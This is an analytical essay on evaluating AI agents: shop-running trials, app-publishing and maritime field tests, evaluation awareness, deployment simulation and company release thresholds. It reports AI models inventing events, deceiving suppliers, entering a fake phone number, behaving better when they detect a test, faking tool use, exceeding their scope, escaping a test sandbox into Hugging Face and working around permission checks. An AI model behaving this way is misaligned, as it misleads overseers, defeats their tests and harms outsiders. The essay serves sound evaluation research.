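Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away some items. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but resumed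 them within days.

On 31 March it described a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist, and wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

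The discounts are better evidence than the blazer episode. Claudius gave in to many customers over several weeks, so anyone planning to use that model in a shop could expect the same. The blazer episode happened once, and one month in one office can't show whether it would happen again, or how often.

### Customers who can't haggle

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of the business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and orders stock from wholesalers by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula simulates the customers, using each product's usual price, usual number of sales and price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of −2, a price 10 percent above the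 usual one cuts sales by 20 percent, before adjustments for things like the weather and the day of the week.

In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The newer Sonnet 3.7 then lost money in the office. The comparison is imperfect because the models and businesses were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the customers. The simulation used a formula in place of customers, so Sonnet 3.5 never had to handle the requests for discount codes that Sonnet 3.7 received in the office.

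The simulation did expose serious failures, though the average hid them. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived and decided to close the business. It then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still being charged. The blazer episode would have been less surprising to anyone who had read the log of that run.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harsher. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds among the additions, and describes the new version as building on lessons from real deployments. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average of $15,515 after a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much, but nobody has done so.

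A simulation can also show faults that would be wrong to test for in a real shop. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their simulated suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which would have cost a wholesaler money in a real trial.

### From the lunchroom to the street

Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. In Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks had mostly disappeared. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, a stock list showing what it had paid for each item, and a proper web browser. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among the changes that helped most.

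A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions while its staff were growing tired of the game, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. It got a better test when it handed the system to new customers, reporters at the Wall Street Journal. They talked the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism adds that the system ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The same weakness had now appeared in two offices with different customers,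 which makes it one of the project's best-supported findings, at least for models of 2025.

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an instruction to make a profit. According to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot, $60,000 was left by mid-September. Luna has not made a profit so far. But nobody gave a human manager the same premises and money, and new shops often lose money in their first months, so the loss alone is weak evidence that Luna is worse than a person.

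Luna made some mistakes that could hardly occur in a simulation without a physical shop. It kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. Another agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, although the kitchen had no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

People also do some of the managing at this "AI-run store". Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy, and the company's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If the shop ever makes a profit, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to Luna.

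### An app for $25 and a wait for $975

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX, a project to run open-world evaluations regularly and with better records. In the first, reported in May 2026, they told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the certificates, forms and review that come after it. The agent would pass if the app was published, and that decision lay with Apple, which had nothing to gain from the result.

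The agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. At first the agent spent $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without prompting, it handed the checks to subordinate agents and shortened its daily notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour.

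People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, such as a login check that only a human may complete, or to a crash in the software that ran the agent. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it could not find login details the team had already given it, then found a stored key that let it carry on.

A worse fault caused no delay. Apple's form had a field for a telephone number, and the agent entered a fake one reserved for fiction, although it had been willing to ask for help with the login. The team had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. They found the number later in the log.

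Apple approved the app even though it had the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a store picture with obvious formatting errors. Publication was a clear but low standard, much like the automated tests, which code could pass even when maintainers would reject it.

### When a benchmark score is too low

Critics usually complain that benchmarks make AI systems look better than they are. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this can happen, because a developer can train a model for any task precise enough to mark automatically. Kelly Hong (2026) gives recent evidence from office work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

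Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark can also make an agent look less able than it is. An agent that could do the job may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because it has used up its quota of requests. The login check in the CRUX trial would have ended an unattended benchmark run with a score of zero, and the agent would have looked incapable of publishing an app. Benchmarks also have to keep each task cheap, because hundreds of runs at $1,000 each would cost too much. They usually report an average, but a government worried about misuse may need to know the best an agent can do with money and help.

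This is a good argument for anyone who wants early warning. It is weaker for a company that wants an agent to work unattended, because the company will meet the same login checks and would also have to deal with a crash. Somebody also has to decide which obstacles are incidental, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

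They also acknowledge other limits. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own. Reviewers can miss things in a very long log. Other teams can't repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet changes, and one run per model isn't enough to rank the models.

The last of these is easy to check with the figures from Vending-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini, with an average of $907, did so in four of five. Suppose Andon Labs had run each model once, and that its chances matched those proportions:

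chance that Sonnet fails to grow and o3-mini grows = 2/5 × 4/5 = 32 percent

So in about a third of such contests, at least, the model with the much lower average would have won.

### A second pair of eyes on the bridge

In the third trial, Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, tested a lookout system made by Orca AI on a small container ship. The system, called SeaPod, uses ordinary and heat-sensing cameras above the bridge to spot other vessels and estimate their distance. Over five days, the ship covered 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta, by way of Bar in Montenegro, with a Lloyd's Register assessor on board.

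Workboat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems* reports that the trial produced 98 observations covering 739 "relevant targets", at intervals of about 30 minutes in open water and 5 minutes in heavy traffic. Of SeaPod's detections, 94 percent were real (its precision), and it detected 98.6 percent of the real targets (its recall).

These figures do not fit together. Workboat365 explains the 94 percent as 635 correct detections out of 739 targets, and SWZ Maritime has the same numbers, but 635 is only 86 percent of 739. Working backwards from the two percentages gives:

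false detections = 635 ÷ 0.94 − 635 = about 41

missed targets = 635 ÷ 0.986 − 635 = about 9

Together with the 635 correct detections, that makes 685, which leaves 54 of the 739 unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as a category missing from the summary. But if all 739 were real vessels and SeaPod found 635 of them, it missed one in seven, and a captain would trust it much less than if it had missed one in seventy.

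The reference values are also doubtful. The assessors compared SeaPod's detections with radar, the positions that ships broadcast by radio, and what people could see from the bridge, but also with SeaPod's own screen and recordings. A person can review the video to confirm that a small boat was there, but the recordings can't reveal an unlit boat that SeaPod, the radar and the crew all missed. Such a boat would not be among the 739 targets, so the true recall may be lower than the published one. At Barbados, by contrast, the astronomers found the longitude from Jupiter's moons without using H4.

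Workboat365, SWZ Maritime and Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* don't say who paid for the trial or give a pass mark. Lloyd's Register was not a complete outsider, since it also ran workshops to help Orca AI collect feedback from crews. None of the three published a margin of error for the percentages or reported how accurately SeaPod estimated distances, which a crew needs to know to avoid a collision. The trial shows that SeaPod can work on a busy ship. Orca AI's co-founder said that the system was already "delivering measurable value", but nobody can measure that value without knowing how many of the detected vessels the crew would otherwise have missed, and none of the three reported this.

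### What one pass is worth

The Board of Longitude worried that one good watch might be luck, and the CRUX agent's single success raises the same doubt. An agent's chance of passing a single trial equals its success rate, so an agent that works one time in ten has a 10 percent chance of passing. The usual statistical standard rejects a success rate only if it would give the observed result less than a 5 percent chance, so one pass rules out only success rates below 5 percent.

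More passes in a row raise that floor, because the chance of *n* passes is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lowest rate that the passes leave standing is therefore:

lowest success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

CRUX would have had to spend about $29,000, at $1,000 a run, and submit 29 unwanted apps to Apple to show that its agent succeeds at least nine times in ten. This assumes that the runs are independent and that Apple's rules and the model don't change between runs.

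The same reasoning applies to SeaPod, which had no downtime during the voyage. A system that breaks down at random, once a week on average, would get through five days without a fault about half the time.

A single failure is much more informative when somebody has claimed high reliability. Suppose a seller says that an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time and a sceptic says 80 percent. A pass is only 1.24 times as likely if the seller is right, so it hardly helps to decide between them, whereas a failure is 20 times as likely if the sceptic is right. But a failure is little evidence of what an agent could achieve with better tools. Claudius, for example, stopped losing money most weeks after its tools improved.

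For some purposes one success is enough. CRUX showed that an agent could get an app through Apple's review with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues had good reason to warn Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer does not need a reliable agent. If each attempt cost $25, with no money wasted on checking for replies, and only one in 20 succeeded, a published app would cost about $500.

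Anyone who needs to measure reliability needs more runs. In a talk on *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' shops and cafés into tests that researchers can repeat. The company has also begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which many agents start their own businesses and compete for profit in the real market. On the benchmark's page, eight of these businesses had each made between zero and four sales and were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503.

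## Models that can tell a test from real use

H4's rate changed with the cold and with its position, whether or not anyone was watching. Engineers can also build a machine that behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled emissions only during it, as regulators revealed in 2015. A language model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to. Its training text includes descriptions of benchmarks and of how AI companies test their products, and it can respond to signs of a test as it does to anything else in a prompt.

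Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. The term covers anything in a model's output or internal activity that distinguishes the two, and it does not imply consciousness. Evaluation awareness can make even a test of ability unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult web searches, and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

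### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5, so given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

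OpenAI researchers later asked a newer model, GPT-5.2, the same question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The gap partly reflects how artificial the tests look. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

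A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never mention testing unprompted. Researchers therefore also count remarks about being tested in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the safety tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. Training can make these remarks more common. A 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a rise from 2 to 20.6 percent between an early and a late stage of one training run.

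Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the testing report published with the model), Anthropic says that awareness of tests was "not always verbalized", so it also examines the model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that signs the model suspected a test are connected to a concrete choice it made.

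By this measure, suspicion influenced a choice in 43 percent of the safety-audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The Mythos 5.2 figure also applies to Fable 5.2, the public version, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

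The complaint in cheema's title is fair, because the 43 percent figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of all transcripts, and suspicion always prevents it. The rate in the 57 percent of transcripts without suspicion is then 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75 percent. If those transcripts are typical of real use, the model would misbehave there nearly twice as often as in the audit. The true rate could be even higher if suspicion arises mostly in the scenarios that most tempt a model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the earlier Mythos Preview, says the model clearly voiced suspicion mainly in scenarios that were extreme or hinted at testing.

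### Does recognition change behaviour?

Experimenters can check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by changing what the model is told and keeping the task the same. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the task tempted an agent to cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and only one added line.

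The 2025 talk describes an experiment in which researchers altered the model instead of the prompt. When they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signal that it was being tested, the model misbehaved covertly more often. This suggests that its good results had depended partly on recognising the test, although interfering with a model's internal activity may also have other effects.

In these cases, as in Volkswagen's, conduct was better under test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. But OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models they studied handled these moments less well in tests than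 in comparable real use.

Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Naming the true purpose and naming a false one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real use.

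The comparison with real use depends on matching the difficulty of the two sets of decisions, which is hard. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because the tasks stayed the same. It may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so revealed what the benchmark measured. Both findings mean that a test score may be too good or too bad, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone.

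### Replaying real conversations

The remedy closest to a sea trial is to build the test from real use. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model, not yet released, then writes the next reply. An automatic grader, itself a language model, checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The forecast is a simple proportion:

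predicted rate = replies the grader flags ÷ conversations replayed

If the grader flags 40 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates. Nobody writes the questions, so the developer has less chance to pick a trial that suits the product. Maskelyne had hinted that Harrison wanted voyages to the West Indies because they would suit his timekeeper.

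Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks of real use of GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, measuring each in cases per 100,000 replies. The table shows seven of them.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
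| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting doubtful facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast, over all the releases, was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, this means a forecast of about 15 or about 7. The best forecasts were much closer. For example, the rate of misstatements about tools tripled, and the simulation had predicted the new rate to within 5 percent.

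The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, twelve were too low and seven were too high. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

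Most of the largest errors came from the simulated surroundings. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results still differed from its real behaviour, so a change in what users were asking could not explain the gap. They estimate that with perfectly simulated surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They attribute the errors from the surroundings mainly to a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, but the fix has yet to be confirmed with a later release.

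An automatic audit of simulated conversations also found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT over the period. The audit was run afterwards, but it would have alerted OpenAI to the problem if it had been run before GPT-5.1's release. However, finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of what else the audit would catch.

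The same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some subtle kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. The agreement between the two columns therefore shows that the simulation resembled real use, but the true amount of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than both.

### Was it better than a simple guess?

OpenAI's usual alternative to the simulation is a set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of misbehaviour both methods covered, there were 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

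An even easier method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation had no overall advantage over this guess for GPT-5.4. It was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its misses were large enough to cancel out this advantage. It did better on the behaviours whose rates changed a lot, where it was closer on 8 of 11. Those are the important ones, but nobody can identify them before release, so a company would have to use the forecasts without knowing which to trust.

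The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But a company deciding whether to release a model would have only the first set, which did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all the versions, including a correction that counted against their method.

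### Rare failures need enormous samples

A replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations replayed. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*.

| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
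|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily.

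An audit can also miss misbehaviour that appears only once, or mistake it for noise. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, auditing 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

Serious misbehaviour can easily be too rare for a small test to catch, and even milder kinds can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary tasks would probably have contained no case.

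Testers can reduce the number of replays they need by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and always within the riskiest thousandth of them, its rate in that group is 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 replays are enough. This works only if testers can identify the risky conversations. Old conversations also contain few requests that only the new model could carry out, so replays can miss failures on those requests, just as repeated voyages to Barbados would not have revealed H4's trouble with frost. These cases still require tests designed to provoke a failure, even if a model recognises many of those tests.

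### Private conversations and public substitutes

OpenAI can replay ChatGPT conversations because it has access to them, which outside researchers normally don't. It used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover all of ChatGPT.

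Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat as a public substitute and replayed about 100,000 of its million conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024 and whose users had agreed to publication. In the main paper's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly accurate for conversations two or three years old, and accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking even appeared at about its real rate.

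The substitute works much less well for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks than for other kinds. WildChat is mostly short chats, while companies now want agents to do long jobs unattended. An outside researcher can therefore roughly check a chatbot this way, but not yet an agent with access to a company's files.

### Can a model recognise the replay?

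GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore misbehave in simulated conversations about as often as in real use. Igor Ivanov, who builds safety tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, says some suspicion during real use is acceptable as long as the model can't tell tests from real use.

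Equal rates of suspicion don't quite prove that a model can't tell a test from real use. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a test before release, an older model has written all the earlier replies, and a more capable model might notice that they aren't in its own style. A direct test would show the new model real and replayed conversations side by side and ask it which is which.

Williams and colleagues ran a test of this kind for coding agents, where realism is hardest to achieve. An agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated ending to the same task mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 percent of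 the time. Giving the simulating model access to the original records, the code and examples of past tool responses raised the figure to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. A stronger judge may still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, instead suggests keeping descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods out of the training data. Cam admits that the case for this rests mostly on intuition and that the experiments are still to be done. Filtering would not remove clues in the test itself, such as a request for `solution.py`, and companies would have to repeat it for every new model as people publish more about their tests.

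## Who sets the pass mark and who observes when AI models are released

A simulation can estimate how often a new model will misbehave, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. The company that built the model usually decides, and it also runs most of the tests and keeps the results. Under the same arrangement, John Harrison would have chosen the limit in miles for the Barbados trial and then taken the observations himself.

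### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that require them to have certain safeguards in place before going further with a model that reaches a measured level of capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if the protections were not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models at their full ability, since a weaker test could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

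Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability may not be deployed until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

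A tester can tell from these definitions what to try, but two honest testers could disagree about how many systems are "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. The safeguard half of the rule is even vaguer, because "sufficiently" depends on who is judging. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

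OpenAI also has a separate framework for Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are exact, but nobody can measure such harm before release, so testers still have to judge whether a model could cause it.

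### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done.

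Holding back a model weeks from launch costs a company money, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a release. But the reported reasons contain no number, so an outsider can't tell what the pass mark was, how far the model fell short, or whether a later one met the same mark. The comparison with the predecessor suggests that the mark was at least partly relative. A rule that each model must behave no worse than the last is easy to apply, but it would pass an unsafe model if the previous one was just as unsafe.

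OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes controls at three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. It gives a figure for one of them: a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider could time this, though an agent can run many commands in 35 seconds.

OpenAI had reason to start observation before release. During internal cybersecurity tests, its agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Testing an AI agent can therefore harm people who had no part in the test, whereas a watch that failed its sea trial could only put the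 ship carrying it off course.

### How GPT-6 Astra was slowed and then released

OpenAI delayed the earlier GPT-6 Astra for a different reason. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This was more cautious than waiting for proof, and it turned out to be right, since OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

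The benchmark was of limited use in reaching that conclusion. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working on them Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. Experts then set it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. Two systems are arguably not "many", but OpenAI chose the cautious reading of its own vague word, which a company in more of a hurry might not have done.

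The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge, because *Path to Astra* gives results without the pass marks they had to meet. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for the previous model. If each attempt were independent, somebody who made eight would have about an even chance of getting through:

chance that at least one of eight succeeds = 1 − 0.915⁸ = 51 percent

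Real attackers would also face software that screens requests and watches for suspicious accounts, so their chances of success are probably lower. But the 91.5 percent figure alone does not show whether the risk was "sufficiently" small.

OpenAI also gave the models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing it. The previous model attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, unless Astra recognised that it was being tested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released Astra to a limited group of organisations, with wider access to follow within days.

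Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's decision to pause some work in August with Anthropic's insistence, a few days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough to continue. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but nobody outside could compare the decisions because each company used its own private standard.

### Companies that change their own terms

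In August OpenAI also admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It now wants every large training run that rewards a model for good results to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so the stricter standard is not yet final.

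In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Its critics think it abandoned a promise when keeping it might have become expensive. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

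Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, and its chief executive has since called for the industry to slow down together. But the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. A commitment to stop only if rivals stop gives the public little protection while they keep going.

Companies have to revise their frameworks as they learn, since a framework from 2023 would have missed much of what happened in 2026. But it matters who can change the terms and when. Parliament treated Harrison unfairly in 1765 by adding conditions after his watch H4 had passed. An AI company can put the public at risk by removing a condition before its model fails it.

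### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt common limits for its own models and commit not to cross them too soon. His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it has never seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers look up the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

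loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

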